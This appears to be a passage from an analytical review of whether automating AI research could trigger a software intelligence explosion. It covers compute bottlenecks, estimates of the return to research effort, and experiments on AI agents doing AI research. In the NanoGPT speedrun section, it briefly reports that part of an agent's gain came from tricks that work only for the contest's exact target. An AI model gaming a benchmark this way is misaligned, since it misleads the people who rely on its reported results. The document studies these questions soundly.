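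But models also grew, so testing an idea on a model close to the current frontier took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions. The two estimates conflict because the price of a unit of computing power fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This suggests that computing can replace labour if the falling price is the relevant one, but that labour can't replace computing if the rising price is.

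Neither estimate is strong evidence on its own. The companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments a company can run is its experimental compute divided by its training compute, so this assumption makes that number the same for every company and year. How companies trade one input against the other is hard to estimate when one of them never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

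The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 under another way of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version they tried, but 0.89 is below the threshold their argument depends on.

A ceiling can also leave room for a very large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which labour and computing power are mild complements. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold. If labour and computing power begin with equal weight, the ceiling falls from about 32-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 to twofold at 0.5. Most of the practical disagreement about compute bottlenecks is over elasticities in this range, which all imply a ceiling but have very different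 consequences for society.

More chips wouldn't remove every limit on automated research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses work that a laboratory can't divide among more researchers. If ten experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the previous result, even a million AI researchers have to wait for all ten to run one after another.

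### Gains that appear only at scale

A fixed stock of chips might limit the improvements themselves as well as the number of tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computing power each innovation saved.

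Most of the innovations saved little computing power. Multiplying the separately measured savings would give a 21.7-fold gain, but all the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because they partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and other changes brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

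Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by comparing model designs at several sizes. The transformer, which today's language models use, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the scale of training in 2023, the switch to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scale, gave a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they could account for gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 3,360-fold. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

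A record of steady algorithmic progress can therefore reflect growth in computing power rather than a stream of new ideas. Suppose a company discovers the transformer and then has no further ideas, but trains on four times as many chips every year. Its efficiency rises every year relative to the LSTM, but not relative to its own previous model. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models improves by about 63% a year against the LSTM and by nothing against a plain transformer. This kind of progress stops if the number of chips stays fixed.

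The last row in Tadepalli's efficiency table comes from the 2.6-fold gain. This figure is probably not the right measure of efficiency progress; if it were, a software intelligence explosion would be far off. A leading company already has a very large stock of chips. Even if that stock stayed fixed and automated researchers discovered another design as good as the transformer, the company could immediately get the full gain available at its present scale. Holding chips fixed only removes the gains that come from using old ideas at larger scales, not those from new ideas.

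There are other reasons not to rely on that row alone. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 budgets from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two designs. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out training by reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering, a change equivalent to a tenfold gain in training compute according to another estimate they cite.

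Their point about discovery may matter more. An idea that helps only at scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, so a laboratory short of computing power may discard it. If many of the best remaining ideas are like this, choosing small experiments cleverly won't save much computing power, and the frontier-experiment version of Whitfill and Wu's model is closer to the truth than the version with raw computing power.

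### Narrow skill and temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to run, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without broad capabilities accelerating too.

Whether broad capabilities keep up depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. Suppose each 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly gain in efficiency by 1.2%, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.2%. If the carry-over to broad capabilities meanwhile falls by 0.3%, their growth rate falls by about 0.1%, even though algorithms are improving at a self-sustaining, accelerating pace. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this might happen if scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but a lack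 of data holds it back in other practical work.

The division is blurry. A narrow acceleration would probably include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, which would have real economic effects. Progress on easy tasks could also help with harder ones. The distinction matters mostly for interpreting evidence about whether improvement gets easier. A laboratory's systems could get rapidly better on tests of AI research while the skills that people outside the laboratory care about improved no faster than before.

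The same unevenness inside AI research can produce a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose training has two stages with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that stage makes the whole process 33% more efficient. Halving it again adds 20%, then 11%, then 6%. However many times AI halves that cost, the whole process will never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start, unless AI also begins to improve the other stage.

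Spurts can also end because one component is close to its natural limit. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, no improvement to the code can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration that sustains itself at present efficiency levels from one that lasts. A company could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a year, then stop meeting it as its components approach their limits.

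They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less where it takes more, as with new model designs. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If both are right, AI will first assist the kind of work that contributed least to past progress in training. That work would still be useful because it lowers running costs, as Tadepalli's efficiency condition requires, at least until those costs approach a limit of their own.

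### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All these limits are strictest when the stock of chips can't grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let it grow in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models several research sectors at once. Better software can speed up research on hardware, which in turn speeds up research on software. AI also raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

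An example with only software and chips shows how this works. In the slowing case of the growth equation, λ is 0.6, β is 0.8 and r is 0.75. A 1% rise in software efficiency increases the yearly gain in efficiency by 0.8%, which is too little to sustain acceleration. A 1% rise in the number of chips increases that gain by 0.6%. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in software raises the number of chips added each year by 0.2%, because better products bring in more money, and that a 1% increase in the existing stock of chips raises it by 0.7%.

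Neither sector can accelerate alone, but the two can accelerate together. Suppose software efficiency rises by 1% and the stock of chips by 0.5%. The yearly gain in efficiency then rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, and the yearly addition of chips rises by 0.2% + 0.35% = 0.55%. Each of these increases is 1.1 times the percentage increase in the corresponding stock, so both growth rates go up. In the general version, which Cunningham and colleagues restate, the effects of a 1% rise in each stock form a matrix, and the 1.1 is its largest eigenvalue. Growth explodes if that eigenvalue is above one. The same principle applies to Burtsev's group of laboratories, none of which is self-amplifying alone.

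This kind of explosion needs more and more chips, so it isn't a software intelligence explosion. But it can happen when r is below one, so an estimate of 0.8 for software research would be less reassuring than it seems. It can also get around a shortage of experimental compute, because the economy can pay for more.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The result holds despite bottleneck tasks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's capability condition.

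The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today. A literal singularity is unlikely, because a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. If research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, research effort can't grow faster than the supply of computing power for long. The pace of an explosion would then depend on how fast the economy can build chips, regardless of the number of AI researchers.

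## What past research effort bought

A field's return to research is roughly the growth rate of its output divided by the growth rate of its research effort, so two historical trends are enough to estimate it. These trends determine only the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. Researchers commonly set λ to 1, which makes β one divided by the return.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that, across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, meaning percentage growth in output per researcher, was declining sharply. Its best-known example is the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double chip density, which Thorstad cites against Bostrom.

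*Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the productivity of chip research fell by 6.8% a year. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by 1.5% a year since 1960, while the productivity of research on them fell by 4 to 6% a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, which amounts to a decline in research productivity of about 5% a year.

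Chip research did worst of the three by this measure, but it had by far the highest return. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, making chips some 35 times as dense. In farming, a doubling of effort raised yields by 20 to 30%. In the whole economy, it raised productivity by about 25%, based on the return of 0.32 that Epoch AI takes from Bloom and colleagues. Epoch AI's own recalculation gave a return of 0.25, or a 19% increase.

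The difficulty exponents differ just as much. With λ set to 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for both crops and the whole economy. Each doubling of the economy's productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the one before, while each doubling of chip density takes 14% more.

The annual decline in research productivity is a poor guide because it mostly reflects hiring. When output grows by a steady percentage, research productivity falls as fast as the number of researchers rises. If an industry adds 7% more researchers every year, its research productivity will fall by about 7% a year, whether its output grows steadily at 35% a year or at 1%.

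Chip density doesn't measure how much research a chip makes possible, so a return of five is weaker support for an intelligence explosion than it sounds. If each doubling of density increased that research by only 10%, the return would be about 0.7.

The low figure for the whole economy also has problems, because it is based on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, call this a terrible measure of innovation.

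Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues count ideas. In the chip study, Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show chip researchers becoming about 64,000 times more productive, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues instead count years of life saved, on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the case studies' results are not comparable, and that an author free to choose how to define an idea can get any answer.

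This is fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The criticism matters less for the return to research, which compares percentages with percentages and needs no unit for ideas. Percentages are also the natural choice for a feedback loop in efficiency, since a 1% gain lets the same chips do 1% more research, whatever the starting efficiency.

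Guzey and colleagues also object that a single technology can run out of improvements while research as a whole keeps finding new ones, which applies to AI as well. Economists doing this study a century or two earlier, they write, would have measured progress in mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes and learned nothing about transistors. Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy, which includes new fields as well as old ones and where the return is no better than in farming.

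### The loop that ran on people

Kremer's 1993 study covers the last million years, a far longer period than any of these, and found that larger populations grew faster. Kremer attributed this to feedback between population and technology, and checked the explanation against a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another and from Europe, Asia and Africa. All of these populations had roughly the same technology at the time. When Europeans reached the other regions after 1492, the largest landmass had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. One would expect this order if technology advanced faster where there were more potential inventors.

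This loop could accelerate with a return to research well below one. Suppose land is fixed and earns a third of farm income, and people have children until food per person falls back to subsistence. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people, and so about 3% more potential inventors, which means growth speeds up as long as the return is above one third. The threshold of one in the growth equation comes from assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency supplies exactly 1% more research labour. If AI systems also became better researchers as they became cheaper, a return below one would be enough for growth to accelerate.

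The loop ended because people had fewer children as they grew richer, not because ideas ran short. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to larger populations and, through them, to more researchers. World population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

Falling birth rates can limit the supply of human researchers, but AI research has no equivalent constraint. A company that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many the same day. If it instead uses the saving to serve more customers or cut prices, the efficiency gain adds nothing to research effort. The return to research measures what research effort produces, not how much of the gain companies reinvest in research.

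### Returns in software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) was one of the first serious attempts to measure the return on research effort in software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each update gains. Elo points are a poor measure of efficiency, so the paper converts them into computing time. An update counts as doubling efficiency if the old version would need twice as much computing time to play as well as the new one. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes.

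The estimated return was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true figure is above one. Epoch AI, which published a summary of the work, calls this weak evidence against runaway growth, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

Using tests to measure effort matters because each test of a chess program consists of thousands of games played by computers. The number of tests therefore tracks experimental compute at least as closely as it tracks human thought, and doubling it is not the same as doubling the number of researchers. The figure of 0.83 may therefore describe what more experiments achieve, while a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on more researchers with a fixed capacity for experiments.

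Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a standard technique for allocating limited resources) and programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The median estimate was above one in all four fields, but none of the differences from one was statistically significant. They based each estimate on a single average growth rate for efficiency, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. One data point per field is not enough to check whether the equation fits, so they give more weight to chess.

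The computer vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. The other two of the four measure the compute needed to run a system.

Later estimates for AI are higher. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the return at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The table lists these with the older figures. Its first three rows are derived from the work of Bloom and colleagues, and the range for chess is two standard errors either side of the estimate.

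| Field | Data | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip and number of researchers, 1971–2014 | 5.1 | – |
| Crops | Yields of four crops and research on them, since 1960 | 0.3 | 0.25–0.38 |
| US economy | Total factor productivity and research effort, since the 1930s | 0.32 | 0.25 in Epoch AI's version |
| Computer chess | Stockfish's efficiency and number of tests, up to 2023 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.13 |
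| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill's estimate, published in 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill's estimate, published in 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models are the only kind of software in the table whose whole range is above one. They are also the most relevant, because automated AI researchers will probably be language models or their descendants.

When human and AI labour are interchangeable, self-sustaining acceleration starts once AI does a share 1/r of the research, where r is the return to research effort. That threshold is 53% of the work at a return of 1.89, 93% at the bottom of the estimated range and 31% at the top. Given this range, a company that had automated half its research labour could be well above the threshold or far below it.

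### How fast AI algorithms improve

Growth in efficiency, the numerator of the return, is better measured for AI than the denominator, but estimates of it still differ widely. The usual reference point is a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability in pretraining fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

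Forethought collects estimates for other kinds of AI. The computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every four months for Go. The figures for translation and Go cover shorter periods and rest on rougher analysis. The price of running a language model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, a tenfold fall each year, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chooses a rate between this one and the slower one for training, with efficiency doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year.

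At that pace, the return to research is above one unless research effort more than quadruples every year. Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that efficiency probably grew faster than that number. If staff at leading AI companies doubled 1.24 times a year, which is Tadepalli's figure, the return would be about 1.6.

Forethought gives reasons to raise such an estimate and reasons to lower it. The training figures leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds. One analysis found that a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. The figures also leave out gains in capability that don't come from efficiency, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more. For example, turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made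 it much more useful, by an amount that can't be measured in computing power. The reasons to lower the estimate are that part of the fall in running costs didn't come from software, and that a fixed number of chips would limit how many experiments automated researchers could run. Forethought concludes that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

More recent figures are higher still. MIRI's post covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after pretraining, and finds that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is catch-up progress, which differs from progress at the frontier because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the outputs of models that have already reached it. The trend line also runs only through the models that were most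 efficient for their time, so it describes the best case rather than the typical one.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at the leading companies and guesses how the companies calculate them. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with three times as many. It then works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient.

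Because some algorithms help more at larger scale, part of that gain came from the larger training run. To remove that part, the company would train a small version of the 2026 model on the 2025 budget, then work out how large a budget the old algorithms would need to match it. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, they would need 2.5 times the 2025 budget. Davidson regards the correction as small and doubts that it would prevent an explosion. Counted in doublings, though, it removes about a quarter of the measured progress, and it would lower a return from 1.3 to 1. The correction is small compared with the disagreement between threefold and tenfold growth, but it matters for any estimate close to the threshold.

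The estimated return depends on both efficiency growth and how research effort is measured. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, threefold efficiency growth gives a return of 1.3 and tenfold growth gives 2.7. If research effort also includes the chips that companies bought for experiments, it grew by about 1.66 doublings a year, and the two returns fall to 0.95 and 2.0. The lowest of these four returns implies that progress will slow down after automation, while the highest implies that it will accelerate.

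### Algorithms against computing power

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories set common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute has become an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

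Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made a similar statement the same day. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude and that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capability. McCandlish also said that progress may keep speeding up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even without much larger training runs, and that computing power remains an important foundation for research.

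These statements are good evidence that efficiency is growing fast. They also make it less likely that most measured progress comes from running old ideas at larger scale, since a company whose training runs stay modest can't gain much that way. But they aren't enough to estimate the return to research. A company may spend little on training its final models after spending a lot on the experiments that showed how, and algorithms could account for a large share of progress whether the return is high or low. Estimating the return would require knowing how fast Anthropic's research staff and experimental compute grew over the same period.

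Kaplan's data also show how much the numerator depends on the measure used. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of reinforcement learning after pretraining. An estimate based on pretraining loss alone would have shown almost no progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

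METR estimates that from the start of 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times as fast as it had between 2022 and 2025, but measured capability did not accelerate comparably. Researchers disagree about why. Part of the reason may be that benchmarks respond slowly to better pretraining, or that each further reduction in loss improves capability less.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this sudden steepening mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. If effort jumped as well, the return on that effort may not have changed, even though the steeper curve looks like the beginning of self-sustaining acceleration.

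### Why the record leaves the return open

Longer data series and better statistics would narrow the ranges in the table, though probably not enough. *Estimating Idea Production* examines several statistical methods and concludes that they can't fully make up for poor measurements or for doubt about which model is right.

Headcount is the easiest measure of research effort to collect, but one of the worst. It counts a new graduate the same as an experienced researcher, so when a growing company hires less experienced people, its headcount overstates the effort it has added. Counting paper authors misses some of the effort in AI, because leading companies keep much of their best work unpublished.

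AI assistance now distorts headcount in the opposite direction, making the return on research effort look higher than it is unless the estimate includes the tools' contribution to effort. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.5 times in a year while a company's research staff doubles once. The return appears to be 1.5. But if better AI tools also made each researcher 50% more productive over that year, research effort actually tripled, which is about 1.6 doublings, and the true return is about 0.95.

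Outside research also contributes to the output without being counted as input. In 2020 Stockfish made one of its largest gains by adopting a type of neural network that the programmer Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Counting the tests that Stockfish's developers ran leaves out Nasu's work. AI companies similarly draw on university research, open-source software and one another's papers.

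This could bias the estimate in either direction. If outside research has grown more slowly than the company's own staff, total effort has grown more slowly than the effort the company measured, and the true return is higher than the measured one. If outside research has grown faster, the true return is lower. In either case, a company that automated its own research and pulled far ahead of everyone else would soon have less outside research to draw on, so it could not count on its earlier return.

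The return may also fall over time, which a historical estimate can hide because it averages over the whole period. Suppose a field's efficiency doubled five times at a return of 2, then five more times at a return of 0.8. Dividing the ten doublings of efficiency by the total doublings of effort gives 1.14, which suggests acceleration even though the return has already dropped below the threshold.

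Chip density doubled 21 times at a roughly steady pace while research effort also grew at a roughly steady rate. Progress in algorithms has been more uneven. In the survey that Forethought uses, close to half of all algorithm families saw essentially no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. A field can apparently keep improving for decades or stop early, and its growth rate in good years doesn't show which will happen. An intelligence explosion would take AI through many more doublings than anyone has observed, and the return to research effort could be quite different over that range.

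The most serious difficulty is that research labour and computing power grew together. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress might be much harder to sustain on a fixed stock of chips.

Suppose a company doubles both its research staff and its experimental compute every year, and its efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. The combined return to the two inputs is then 1.5. If the staff are responsible for all the progress, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would get the same return, and growth would accelerate. If staff and chips contribute equally, AI researchers would get a return of only 0.75, and growth would slow down. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and twenty more years of the same growth would not show which is right.

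A period in which only one input grew would be far more informative, but the leading companies have never had one, because they hire people and buy chips at the same time. Someone would have to vary the number of researchers while holding computing power fixed, or the reverse, and record how much progress each arrangement produced.

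## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

AI agents make controlled comparisons easier. A company can run the same agent on the same problem from the same starting point, first with a small budget and then with a large one, which it can't do with a human team. Most experiments so far have compared agents with human researchers, and a few also show what happens as easy improvements become scarce.

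### Where extra spending stops helping

METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure assumes that returns to spending diminish faster for agents than for humans. If that stops being true, no budget gives equal progress and the horizon is undefined.

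METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six changes that together cut the time by 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind the contest's other records. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or $2,500 at a junior AI researcher's pay.

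Six models then worked alone, starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on running itself and on chips for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, a gain that would have cost roughly $3,750 in human labour. Spending the full $10,000 on human labour would have made training about 4% faster.

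The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. If people can save 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120. If it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, more than METR spent on the run. The 1.5% gain doesn't depend on that price, but the contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of it. Some of the rest came from tricks that work only for the contest's exact target.

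METR's figures for people are better evidence on whether problems get harder. While training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half, the human labor cost of each further 1% reduction hardly changed. In Jones's equation, that means a difficulty exponent β close to zero, even lower than the exponent for computer chips. The contributors said their tools and intuition improved, but the remaining ideas became scarcer.

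METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range, and the contest's early history supports this doubt. At first, contributors mostly adopted known techniques and paid only about $200 for each 1%. The cost rose about twelvefold once those techniques ran out. Both figures exclude the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes.

### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent's gains flatten while people keep making progress. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the lower ones. In slightly different notation, their equation is:

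unpicked share = s · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − s) · e^(−by)

Here s is the share of apples the agent can reach, x and y are spending on agents and people, and a and b are the rates at which agents and people find apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 40. A week of work by either the agent or a human costs $1,000. In a week, the agent picks half of the remaining apples within its reach, and the human picks a tenth of all the remaining apples. The table shows the total picked.

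| Weeks of work | Agent alone | Human alone | Agent for two weeks, then human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

The human overtakes the agent after about 4.6 weeks, so the expenditure horizon is about $4,600. But a sensible employer would switch to the human much earlier, because after two weeks the agent would pick only 5 apples in the next week and the human would pick 7. The agent picks 30 apples in those two weeks. The human alone would have needed 3.4 weeks to pick that many, so using the agent saves 1.4 weeks. The saving is permanent but doesn't grow, because the human still picks a tenth of the remaining apples each week. Running a second copy of the agent on the same tree would add little.

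Progress becomes fast again when a new model with a longer reach arrives. If a model that can reach 60% of the way up the tree arrives after week five of the mixed plan, about 22 unpicked apples are within its reach. It picks 11 of them in its first week, compared with 5 for a human. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to jump with each new generation of models, although frequent releases would make the overall curve look smooth.

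To model self-improvement, they let the apples picked by one generation increase the reach of the next. Suppose a new model's extra reach brings 10 new apples, and each apple adds 1.2 rungs of reach to its successor. If every rung holds one apple, later generations gain 12, 14.4 and 17.3 apples without human help. If apples are sparser higher up and each rung holds only 0.7, later generations gain 8.4, 7.1 and 5.9, and the process fades. The outcome depends on how many easy improvements lie just beyond the present models' reach, which nobody has measured.

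This is a problem for the historical estimates of the return to research, because they describe human researchers, who could reach the whole tree. In the model, proportional returns stay constant for human effort but decline for an agent's effort, so a return of 1.5 for people may not apply to agents that replace them.

METR's curves and results from other projects have roughly the predicted shape. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and training became 11% faster. That is far more than the 1.5% gain on NanoGPT, where many people and some earlier agents had already found the easier improvements. However, the model leaves out the cost of experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of spending in most of METR's runs.

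### Getting more out of each experiment

A researcher can run fewer experiments by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended tasks, which include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, carries them out. Each run is limited to 40 hours of compute on a single H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time.

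Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline for the models. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model is twice as efficient. The table shows results for some of the 20 models, with the best expert set to 1.

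| Model | Efficiency with experimental compute | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beats the best expert, though by an uncertain margin. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

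Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no significant acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, efficiency rose eightfold while the final score rose by 63%, or about 17% for each doubling of efficiency. Diminishing returns within each task would produce this pattern, because a better researcher reaches any given score much sooner, then spends the rest of the budget on gains that are harder to find. Whether 17% is a lot depends on the scale, since an extra point near the limit of what the data allow may be worth more than an early one.

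The tasks also stay the same from one model to the next, so the three-month doubling doesn't show whether the next improvement at the frontier takes less work than the last.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it rated none as having a major component new to the research literature. The better submissions mostly combined published techniques. The experts invented nothing by this standard either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

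### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems with no score to optimize. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers, had an agent write its own paper on it, and asked the original authors to review the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was whether a language model's persona can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

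Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for chips. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and dropped them when the tests failed.

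The agent working on the detector discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their running-cost budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have led to a positive result. Progress flattened as it did in METR's curves, this time on problems where no score was available.

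Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases would matter more if the papers had been borderline. The lack of a human comparison on equal terms is a bigger problem. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and the study doesn't show what experts new to those questions could have written in six days.

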